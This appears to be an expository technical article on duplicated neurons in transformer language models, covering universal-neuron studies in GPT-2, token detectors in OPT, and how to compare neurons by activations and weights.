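# Duplicated neurons in transformer language models and the explanations for them

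## What a neuron computes and what counts as a duplicate

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately. Each MLP layer consists of a few thousand units called neurons. Researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts often start with neurons, because some are active on inputs that are easy to describe, such as a particular word or a medical text.

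Some neurons are active on nearly the same inputs as other neurons in the same model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports a surprising number of them in GPT-2-style models. The paper notes that this appears wasteful, since one neuron with a larger output could seemingly replace several, and lists five possible explanations. Whether such neurons are duplicates depends on what a neuron computes and which of its properties one compares.

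### One neuron, step by step

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, and the model computes its prediction from the vector that stands there after the last layer. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. In GPT-2 medium the figures are 1,024 and 4,096, which over 24 layers makes 98,304 neurons. The output of one MLP layer is

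$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after a normalisation that fixes its mean and variance, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The matrix notation hides the individual neurons. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ is the input weight vector of neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its output weight vector, so the same formula reads

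$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_j \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}^j)\; w_{\text{out}}^j .$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The dot product $w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x$ is large when the residual stream points in the direction of the input weights. The bias shifts the result up or down, and the nonlinearity turns it into the neuron's activation, a single number. In GPT-2 the nonlinearity is GELU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −2 and the dot product on a token is 4, the input to GELU is 2 and its output is about 1.95, so the layer adds about 1.95 times the output weight vector to the residual stream. If the dot product is 0, the input to GELU is −2 and its output is about −0.05, so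 the neuron adds almost nothing. The input weights and bias determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

Many newer models use a gated version of this layer, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) writes as $W_o[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x]$, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models of this sort, among them Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, and gave the activation of a single neuron as

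$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x).$$

Swish (another name for SiLU) is a curve much like GELU. When the gate product is large and the second product is strongly negative, the activation is also strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ doesn't change a gated neuron's behaviour. This complicates the search for duplicates, because two gated neurons can do exactly the same job even though their $w_{\text{in}}$ vectors point in opposite directions and one activation is always the negative of the other. The GPT-2 models have no gates, so each of their neurons has a single vector of input weights.

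### Features and shared neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a year". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively used the third. In their account, a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and represents several features present at once as the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

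In this account, a direction need not coincide with a neuron, but Elhage and colleagues give a reason why it might. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions and encourages features to align with them. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. It therefore makes much more sense to look for duplicates among neurons than among the stream's coordinates.

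A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. Superposition causes interference, which means that an estimate of one feature also includes traces of others that share its neurons or directions.

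In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, a single unit that carries two features. Each feature, $f_1$ and $f_2$, equals 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The unit's value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A later stage can take the positive part of $h$ as its estimate of $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as its estimate of $f_2$. Both estimates are right unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel, $h$ is 0, and both look absent. At $p = 0.01$ this happens on one input in ten thousand, and the expected squared error summed over the two features is $2p^2 = 0.0002$. If the unit carried $f_1$ alone and the later stage always took $f_2$ to be absent, the error would be $p = 0.01$, fifty times as large. Sharing a unit therefore reduces the error when features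 are rare, but only because the later stage is nonlinear. A linear estimate recovers no more than half the variance of each feature, however small $p$ is.

The unit in this example can take either sign. A gated neuron can do this too, but a GELU neuron's output can be only slightly negative. A polysemantic GELU neuron is therefore more likely to be positive for both of its features, and other neurons have to supply the information that distinguishes them.

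A polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence that the model had too few neurons for its features. Shi and colleagues note that when two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each of the two neurons responds to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Random initialisation can also leave two features on one neuron when the network has neurons to spare.

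### Three senses of "duplicate"

Two neurons can be alike in their weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A neuron counts as an exact copy of another if its input and output weights both point in nearly the same directions as the other's and its bias matches.

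They may instead be alike in their activations. Here one runs the model over a large body of text, records both activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ at every token, and computes the Pearson correlation

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(a_j - \mu_j)]}{s_i\, s_j},$$

with $\mu$ for the means and $s$ for the standard deviations. Gurnee and colleagues used this measure, over 100 million tokens, to match neurons between separately trained models, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses it for that purpose. It applies equally well to two neurons of one model. A functional duplicate is a neuron that fires on nearly the same inputs as another in the same model, whatever its weights.

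Lastly, two neurons may have a similar effect on the output, so that each pushes the prediction the same way and one can partly make up for the loss of the other. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Setting all six to zero changed the prediction drastically, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. This divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Removing six random neurons left it near zero on most prompts. Removing only one of the original six did almost no damage, which suggests that they can at least partly substitute for each other. Because they are in different layers, they receive different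 versions of the residual stream and can't be merged by simply adding up their output weights.

Two neurons in the same layer with identical input weights and biases have identical activations on every input. If their output weights are also identical, their effects are too. The converse is false, and an example with two neurons is enough to show this.

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. Suppose that $u$ is present whenever the token has four digits, and $v$ whenever the token is a four-digit year. Neuron A has input weights $4u$, neuron B has input weights $4v$, and both have a bias of −2. The cosine similarity of their input weights is 0, but in a corpus where every four-digit number is a year, both neurons have an activation of 1.95 on the same tokens and −0.05 on all the rest, so their correlation is 1. If years make up 1% of tokens and other four-digit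 numbers, such as prices, make up 0.05%, A responds to those other numbers and B does not, but their correlation is still about 0.98.

If two neurons have equal biases, their inputs to the nonlinearity differ by $(w_A - w_B)\cdot x$. The neurons can be highly correlated as long as this difference is small for the values of $x that commonly occur. The correlation therefore depends on the text as well as the neurons, and two highly correlated neurons may behave quite differently on tokens that are rare in the text.

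Correlated activations do not guarantee similar effects either, because correlation ignores the output weights. If A and B had opposite output vectors, they would fire together and cancel each other on every year. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found a similar mismatch in small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They grouped the hidden units of 249 networks both by how the units respond to inputs and by how changes in the units alter the output or the loss. Different measures of the response gave much the same groups, and so did different measures of the effect, but the two sets of groups had little in common. This is a reason to distinguish the senses of "duplicate", but networks with 64 units per hidden layer are too different from language models to show how often those senses diverge in GPT-2.

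Descriptions in words are an even less reliable guide to whether two neurons are duplicates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of one neuron for zebra stripes and another for the stripes of a striped boarfish. The two neurons are close in meaning but may serve quite different purposes in a model that has to distinguish the two animals.

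### The puzzle and five explanations

For neurons with identical input weights $w$ and bias $b$, the charge of waste rests on one line of algebra:

$$w_{\text{out}}^1\,\sigma(w\cdot x + b) + w_{\text{out}}^2\,\sigma(w\cdot x + b) = (w_{\text{out}}^1 + w_{\text{out}}^2)\,\sigma(w\cdot x + b).$$

If two neurons always have the same activation, merging them into one and summing their output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged on every input. If their output vectors are equal, the merged neuron has twice the output weight of either original. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of several changes to a network's weights that preserve its function. A neuron can also be split into any number of copies, provided their output weights add up to the original's. We therefore can't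 tell from the function alone whether a network should have one neuron for a feature or five.

Duplicate neurons look wasteful because the model could use the extra neuron for something else. Larger models perform better, which suggests that capacity is useful, and if superposition is common, many features already share neurons because the model has too few to give each feature its own. Under those conditions, it is strange that training would produce a second neuron for a feature that already has one.

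The identity does not extend to functional duplicates, because it requires equal input weights and not just correlated activations. Replacing neuron B of the example with the best linear prediction of its activation from A's loses about 5% of the variance in B's activation, and nearly all of that error falls on the four-digit numbers that are not years. The loss matters only if the model uses the difference between the two neurons.

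Gurnee and colleagues put forward these explanations for the neurons they saw:

1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, creates an incentive to spread a computation over several neurons.
2. Dropout, the random zeroing of values during training, could reward spare copies, although in these GPT-2 models it acts on the output of the MLP layer and not on the neurons themselves.
3. The extra neurons are leftovers that were useful earlier in training and that training has failed to remove.
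4. The neurons share a common feature, but they are polysemantic and each also responds to a different set of rarer features.
5. The neurons form an ensemble, in which each estimates the same feature with a partly independent error and the errors tend to cancel in the sum.

Weight decay, dropout and leftovers from training are explanations of how copies might arise. The rare-feature and ensembling explanations give reasons why the neurons may not be copies at all. Neurons that serve different rare features need different input weights, and an ensemble of exact copies would be pointless because each member would make the same error on every input. Several of the five explanations could be true together, even of the same group of neurons, but comparing weights still gives some evidence about which ones apply. Gurnee and colleagues took the scarcity of near-identical weight vectors as evidence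 for rare features and ensembling.

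## The duplicated neurons found in GPT-2 and related models

Gurnee and colleagues came across duplicated neurons while investigating whether separately trained models end up with the same neurons. They expected neurons that recur across models to be easier to interpret and more often monosemantic. They called a neuron universal if models trained from other random seeds had neurons whose activations correlated closely with its own.

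### The search for universal neurons

The search mainly covered ten replications of GPT-2 from a group at Stanford, five small and five medium. Models of the same size differ only in the random seed. The search also covered Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but was trained on a different dataset and without dropout.

For a neuron $i$ in model $a$, Gurnee and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in model $b$, and kept the highest value. They then did the same for models $c$, $d$ and $e$. They used activations from 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, excluding padding, newlines and beginning-of-sequence tokens. There are nearly ten billion neuron pairs between two GPT-2 medium models, so the program updated running sums instead of storing the activations.

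The highest of 98,304 correlations will usually be well above zero even if no neuron in the other model does the same job. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random Gaussian matrix, which approximately rotates the layer's activation space. Each entry of the result is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons themselves, so if the neuron axes were not special, neuron $i$ would correlate about as well with the best mixture as with the best neuron. The excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models:

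$$\varrho_i = \frac{(p_b - q_b) + (p_c - q_c) + (p_d - q_d) + (p_e - q_e)}{4}$$

Here $p_b$ is the highest correlation of neuron $i$ with any neuron in model $b$, $q_b$ is its highest correlation with any random mixture from model $b$, and the terms for the other models are defined the same way. For example, a neuron whose highest correlations average 0.85 with single neurons and 0.25 with random mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.60.

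Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, which they report as 1.23%, although it works out to 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small, or roughly 460 and 1,530 neurons out of 36,864. They suggest that universal neurons become less common in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of neurons but different shares of universal ones.

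The matches were fairly consistent across models. For neurons above the threshold, the best correlation in the most similar of the four other models was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar. The closest match also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

Universal neurons typically have a large negative bias. They are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. A high correlation between two of them therefore mostly reflects agreement on those few tokens.

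### Duplicates within one model

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

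In this formula, $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the share of tokens labeled yes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. A neuron whose activation is always 1.95 on years and −0.05 on everything else would score 1 for the label "is a year".

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which is active roughly if and only if the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates in the same model. The paper plots the activations of several groups of these near-duplicates in GPT-2 medium.

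Alphabet neurons are most active on a single letter and somewhat less active on tokens that begin with it. The search found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, including several near-duplicates for some letters.

The largest group consists of 105 neurons that are active on the beginning-of-sequence token. These look like the clearest case of wasted neurons. Nothing comes before that token, so the residual stream there is the same vector for every text, and each neuron has one fixed activation on it. If several neurons in a layer were active only there, their combined contribution would be a fixed vector, which a single neuron could add instead.

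These neurons may do more than respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. The correlations excluded that token, so a shared response to it can't have made the neurons universal. If all 105 passed the threshold, their activations on ordinary text must also match across seeds. Those activations could still be tiny, because correlation ignores scale. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium were of this kind. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so their size is some reason to think that the model uses these neurons.

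For the unigram neurons, the paper offers an idea about what they are for. A model starts each position with a vector from a table, the token embedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron that is active only on token $t$, with activation $\alpha$, turns the row $e_t$ into

$$e_t + \alpha\, w_{\text{out}} .$$

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding table does not hold all the information about individual tokens that the model needs, and that early neurons create an "extended" embedding with more capacity. The table may fall short because GPT-2 uses it both to represent the current token and to score candidates for the next one, so training has to fit each row to both purposes.

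This would explain why unigram neurons exist, but not why one word has several. If several neurons in a layer each have a fixed activation on the same token and are inactive elsewhere, one neuron could replace them, as with the beginning-of-sequence token. The extra neurons extend the embedding only if they respond differently to something, such as the word's spelling variants.

The search can't measure how common duplicates are in these models, because it compared neurons in different models. A neuron's score depends on its best match in the other four seeds, not on the other neurons in its own model. Gurnee and colleagues noticed the duplicates while examining neurons that had already passed the test, and they didn't report how many of the 1,253 have one. They could have counted these by running the same program with model $a$ on both sides.

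Duplicates also affect the count of universal neurons. If one model has three neurons for the word "on" and the models trained from other seeds have one each, all three match the same neuron in each of the other models and count as universal. The 1,253 universal neurons may therefore represent considerably fewer features. If the 105 beginning-of-sequence neurons all belong to that set, they alone make up 8% of it.

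The inspection was also selective, concentrating on universal neurons, which make up just over 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium. Duplicates may be common among the rest too, although the weights give some reason to doubt it.

### Token detectors in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied similar neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets every negative value to zero, so a neuron is active whenever its output is above zero and no other threshold has to be chosen. The study used only records of whether each neuron was active, collected over more than five million tokens.

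In this study, a neuron counts as a token detector if it meets two strict conditions. First, five or fewer different tokens must account for 95% of its activations. Second, the tokens that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time they occur must together account for at least 95% of its activations. The researchers excluded the beginning-of-sequence token because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. Neurons that respond to this token are evidently not unique to GPT-2.

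Larger models have more token detectors, and the 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351. Each detector usually responds to variants of one word. For example, one responds to "title" and "titles" with and without a capital or a preceding space, and another responds to eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself".

The detectors in different OPT layers mostly respond to different tokens. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues found that most of the tokens detected in each layer had no detector in any earlier layer, and the same was true of three-token sequences. They call this "ensemble-like" behaviour, meaning that the layers divide the vocabulary among themselves. Ensembling as an explanation of duplicates means almost the opposite, because the members of such an ensemble all estimate the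 same feature.

If each layer had its own detector for the same common words, all the layers together would cover about as many tokens as a single layer. The OPT results are therefore good evidence against wholesale duplication from one layer to the next, but they don't rule out a moderate amount. The paper's four example detectors respond to four, four, seven and eight tokens. If four were typical, 5,351 detectors with no overlap would cover about 21,000 tokens, twice the study's minimum. But the examples may not be typical, and the study did not report how many detectors each token has.

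The figures are also weak evidence about duplicates within a layer, because a layer that covers 1,500 tokens could have one detector for each word or several. The strict test also excludes some of the neurons most relevant to duplication. A neuron that is active on one word and on a range of rare, unrelated tokens fails the test if the rare tokens make up more than 5% of its activations. Two such neurons for the same word could be functional duplicates even though neither is a token detector.

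Voita and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the detectors add a vector to the residual stream that points away from the tokens that activate them. These neurons therefore remove information about the current token while promoting possible next ones. This might help explain why later layers cover new tokens, since a token would be harder to detect again once an early layer has partly removed its identity. They did not test this explanation.

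Some neurons in OPT respond to position rather than to words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons have similar patterns of activity across positions, but the patterns are shifted relative to one another. Together the ten cover every position, and Voita and colleagues conclude that none is redundant. Describing them all only as "position neurons" would make them look like duplicates.

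In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. This may be the most important result for explaining the duplicates. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns and so have neurons to spare. If so, a duplicate would not take a neuron away from another feature. Duplicates are wasteful only if neurons are scarce, and scarcity is most doubtful in the early layers, where GPT-2's duplicated unigram neurons are found.

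Some models have few or no dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalisation after each block instead of before it, has none. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) counted dead neurons in six models. It counted a neuron in OPT-6.7B as dead if its activation was always exactly zero, and a neuron in the other models, which do not use ReLU, as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. Dead neurons made up 23% of the first layer's neurons in OPT-6.7B and 22% in Phi-2, which uses GELU. There were almost none in the first layers of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, which are all gated. Neither study included GPT-2.

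### Later searches and counts

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the universality search on five GPT-2 small models from the same Stanford group. They used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They computed the correlations over five million tokens, with the same rotated baseline, and tried three thresholds. The table shows the share of neurons that passed.

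| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons are present after a quarter of the training, and most of those remain universal later. The share of neurons counted as universal varies much more with the threshold than with the checkpoint. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share almost fivefold, so any single percentage depends as much on the threshold as on the model.

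The 5.71% at 300,000 steps is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the finished model, but this doesn't show that universal neurons disappear towards the end of training, because the two studies used different methods. Nandan and colleagues used a twentieth as many tokens. They also applied the threshold to each of the other models separately and then averaged the shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the correlations before applying the threshold. Both studies found that a few per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small are universal, but neither counted duplicates within a model.

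The newest and largest search of this kind is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which compares models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and gated Qwen2.5 families, up to about 30 billion parameters. Two neurons from different models count as a match only if each is the other's most highly correlated neuron. When the researchers shuffled the positions of one model's activations, so that the two models' activations no longer lined up on the same text, only 20 to 100 matches remained. The number of matches grows as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a fiftyfold increase in neurons gives only about 7 to 15 times as many matches. This supports the suggestion that larger models have more universal neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total.

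This method is even less suited to finding duplicates than the original one. If one model has five neurons for a word and the other has one, the method pairs the single neuron with its best match and discards the other four. The search by Gurnee and colleagues would have counted all five.

To explain the power law, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* treats training as the division of a limited capacity among features. The model maximises

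$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $w_r$ is the importance of feature $r$, $N$ is the number of neurons, $\kappa$ is a constant, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly the best single neuron for the feature separates it from others. Only the best neuron enters the sum. A second neuron for the same feature would use some of the capacity and gain nothing, so a model that followed this rule would have no duplicates. That some models do have them suggests that a second neuron either has a benefit that the formula leaves out or costs less than it assumes.

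Few studies count duplicated neurons within a single model. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) grouped neurons whose activations are highly correlated, both within and across layers, but it used "neurons" to mean the entries of the layers' output vectors, not MLP neurons. Singh and Sajjad applied a similar measure to MLP neurons in two larger models to test whether storing the weights at lower precision makes more neurons redundant. They counted pairs in the same layer with a correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value, in the first, middle and last layers. At full precision, they found 21,644 such pairs in Llama-2-7B and 907,352 in Phi-2. At lower precision, the number rose by up to 11% in Llama-2-7B and fell by up to 17% in Phi-2.

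In Llama-2-7B, the highly correlated pairs are about 0.012% of the roughly 182 million possible within-layer pairs in three layers of 11,008 neurons each. It is hard to tell from pair counts how many neurons are duplicated, because $n$ neurons that all correlate with one another make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A single group of about 210 neurons could produce the whole count for Llama-2-7B, and a group of about 1,350 could produce the count for Phi-2. The same counts could also come from thousands of separate pairs. In Phi-2, some of the pairs may involve the many first-layer neurons that hardly respond to anything, since correlation can be high even when both activations are close to zero.

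Another limitation is that Singh and Sajjad took the activations from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Every prompt begins with the same instruction and ends with the same word, and many of the questions are only about as long as this repeated text. Two neurons that respond to different parts of the instruction might well look alike on these prompts, even if they behave differently on varied text. For the gated Llama model, the activations were also measured directly after the nonlinearity, so they appear to cover only the gate. Two neurons with the same gate value can still differ in the second product, and therefore in their full activation.

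The study shows highly correlated neurons in models much larger than GPT-2, including one gated model, and the number of such neurons varies greatly between models. Nobody appears to have published a count of functional duplicates over a broad range of text for GPT-2 or for any larger or gated model.

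## Measuring duplication in the weights

A search for exact copies needs no text, because the weights don't change with the input. One computes the cosine similarity between a neuron's weight vector and that of every other neuron in the model, and keeps the highest value. Gurnee and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, once with the input weights and once with the output weights, and used the result to choose between their five explanations. In the June 2024 journal version, they present the result as one of several that they do not fully understand.

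### Preparing the weights

The numbers in a model's files need some preparation before a cosine between them means much. Before each MLP layer, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream vector $x$ in two steps:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}, \qquad y = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta .$$

The first step gives the entries of every vector a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second multiplies each entry by its own learned number from $\gamma$ and adds another from $\beta$. Because the second step is linear, one can fold it into the input weights and bias that follow:

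$$W_{\text{in}}(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b_{\text{in}} = \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + \big(b_{\text{in}} + W_{\text{in}}\beta\big).$$

The neurons compute exactly what they did before, but their weights now apply directly to $\hat{x}$.

Folding $\gamma$ into the weights can change the sign of a cosine. Suppose one neuron has weights of 1 and 3 on two entries of the residual stream, another has 1 and −3, and both have zeros everywhere else. The cosine of the raw weights is −0.8, so the neurons look nearly opposite. If $\gamma$ is 1 for the first entry and 0.1 for the second, the folded weights are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), with a cosine of 0.83. The raw weights exaggerate the difference between the neurons because they leave out $\gamma$, which shrinks the second entry tenfold before the neurons receive it.

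The next step is to centre each neuron's input weights by subtracting their mean. The entries of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero, so $\hat{x}$ is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and any component of the weights along that vector has no effect on the neuron. Centring removes this component. If two neurons' weights shared the same component of length 2 along the all-ones vector, and their remaining components were perpendicular and of length 1, the cosine between the weights would be 4/5 before centring and 0 after.

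The output weights need centring for a similar reason. Every later layer begins by subtracting the mean of the residual stream, so any constant that a neuron adds to every entry has no effect. *further comments*, a set of notes on the TransformerLens library that Gurnee and colleagues used, describes the residual stream as effectively having one dimension fewer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) centres a model's embeddings in the same way and notes that this loses no generality.

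Folding has no counterpart for the output weights because many later layers read what a neuron adds to the stream, and each has its own $\gamma$. A cosine between output weights treats all remaining directions as equally important, even though later layers may amplify some and hardly respond to others.

### What the cosine leaves out

A cosine compares directions only. It is the same whether a weight vector has length 1 or length 10, and it does not depend on the bias. Both affect when a neuron is active. Since $\hat{x}$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, the input to the nonlinearity is

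$$\sqrt{d}\;\|w\|\cos(w,\hat{x}) + b .$$

The length of $w$ determines how steeply this value rises as the residual stream turns towards $w$, and the length and bias together determine where it crosses zero. Neuron A from the earlier example has input weights $4u$ and a bias of −2. Suppose a third neuron has the same input weights but a bias of −10. If the strength of $u$ varies between 0 and 3, A becomes active at about 0.5 and the third neuron at about 2.5. Their input weights have a cosine of 1, but no single neuron could replace them, because A detects that $u$ is present and the third neuron detects that it is unusually strong. Comparing lengths and biases would be particularly useful for universal neurons, because they tend to have long weight vectors and large negative biases.

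Keeping only each neuron's highest cosine also misses pairs that point in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe such a pair in the last two layers of GPT-2 medium, with a cosine of −0.886 between the output weights. Fixing the last-layer neuron at larger values made the model's next-token predictions less certain, while doing the same to the other neuron made them more certain.

Gated neurons have two input vectors, and neurons that share only one of them can behave quite differently, so a single cosine is not enough even to compare when two neurons are active. A search must also allow for copies in which the signs of the second input vector and the output vector are both reversed. Neither issue affects the three models that Gurnee and colleagues compared.

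### How similar random neurons would be

When a neuron is compared with tens of thousands of others, its best match will have a positive cosine similarity even if the weights are random. A short calculation gives the size of this chance similarity.

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. If we rotate the space so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between many random directions, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the dimension grows.

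For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding $z$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $N$ random neurons, about one will exceed $z$ when $N e^{-z^2/2} = 1$, which gives $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the best match to expect by chance:

$$\cos_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}} .$$

The closest pair in the whole model will be closer than this, because there are about $N^2/2$ pairs to choose from. In Cai and colleagues' result for this case, the leading term is $4 \ln N$ instead of $2 \ln N$.

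| Model | Neurons $N$ | Dimensions $d$ | Typical cosine of one pair | Best match for one neuron | Closest pair in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

These figures are slightly too high because the formulas keep only the largest term. A more exact calculation gives best matches of about 0.15 and 0.13. Restricting the search to a single layer also makes little difference, because the best match depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. For one layer, the simple formula gives 0.14 in GPT-2 small and 0.13 in GPT-2 medium. Pythia-160M has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, so it has the same chance level.

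Training does not produce random directions, so a pair of neurons with a cosine of 0.3 is not the extreme coincidence it would be if the weights were random. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input weights nearly opposite to their own output weights, with cosines that reach about −0.8. Two random directions in these models would rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.1.

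Neurons may also share a limited set of useful directions. If the weights were random but all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best match among 36,864 neurons would have a cosine of about 0.4, even with no duplicates. A best match of 0.4 in a trained model could mean that two neurons have something specific in common, or only that most neurons read from the same small part of the residual stream. A fairer baseline would use random vectors with the same covariance as the trained weights, so that they vary along the same directions to the same extent. The chance level in the table is better for ruling out coincidence than for identifying duplicates, which should have cosines close to 1.

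### The results for GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues found very few literal duplicates in the three models. They plotted each neuron's cosine similarity to its closest match, in separate histograms for input and output weights, and coloured the neurons by whether they are universal. They did not give a count of literal duplicates or the similarity threshold for calling a neuron one.

Separate histograms for input and output weights can only give an upper limit on the number of exact copies. A neuron's closest match by input weights may be a different neuron from its closest match by output weights, so a neuron can have high values in both histograms without having a copy. Input weights matter most for the claim that duplicated neurons are wasteful, because two neurons can be merged exactly without matching output weights. If hardly any neurons have a near-identical partner by input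 weights, hardly any pairs can be merged exactly.

The universal neurons were much more similar to their closest matches than other neurons were to theirs. This fits the impression that duplicates are common among universal neurons, but the closest match may not be a duplicate. Many universal neurons are unigram neurons in the first two layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of token and position embeddings. Related words usually have similar embeddings, so a neuron for "on" might have weights similar to those of a neuron for "in". Neurons in early layers might also have more similar weights in general. Comparing universal neurons only with others in the same layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

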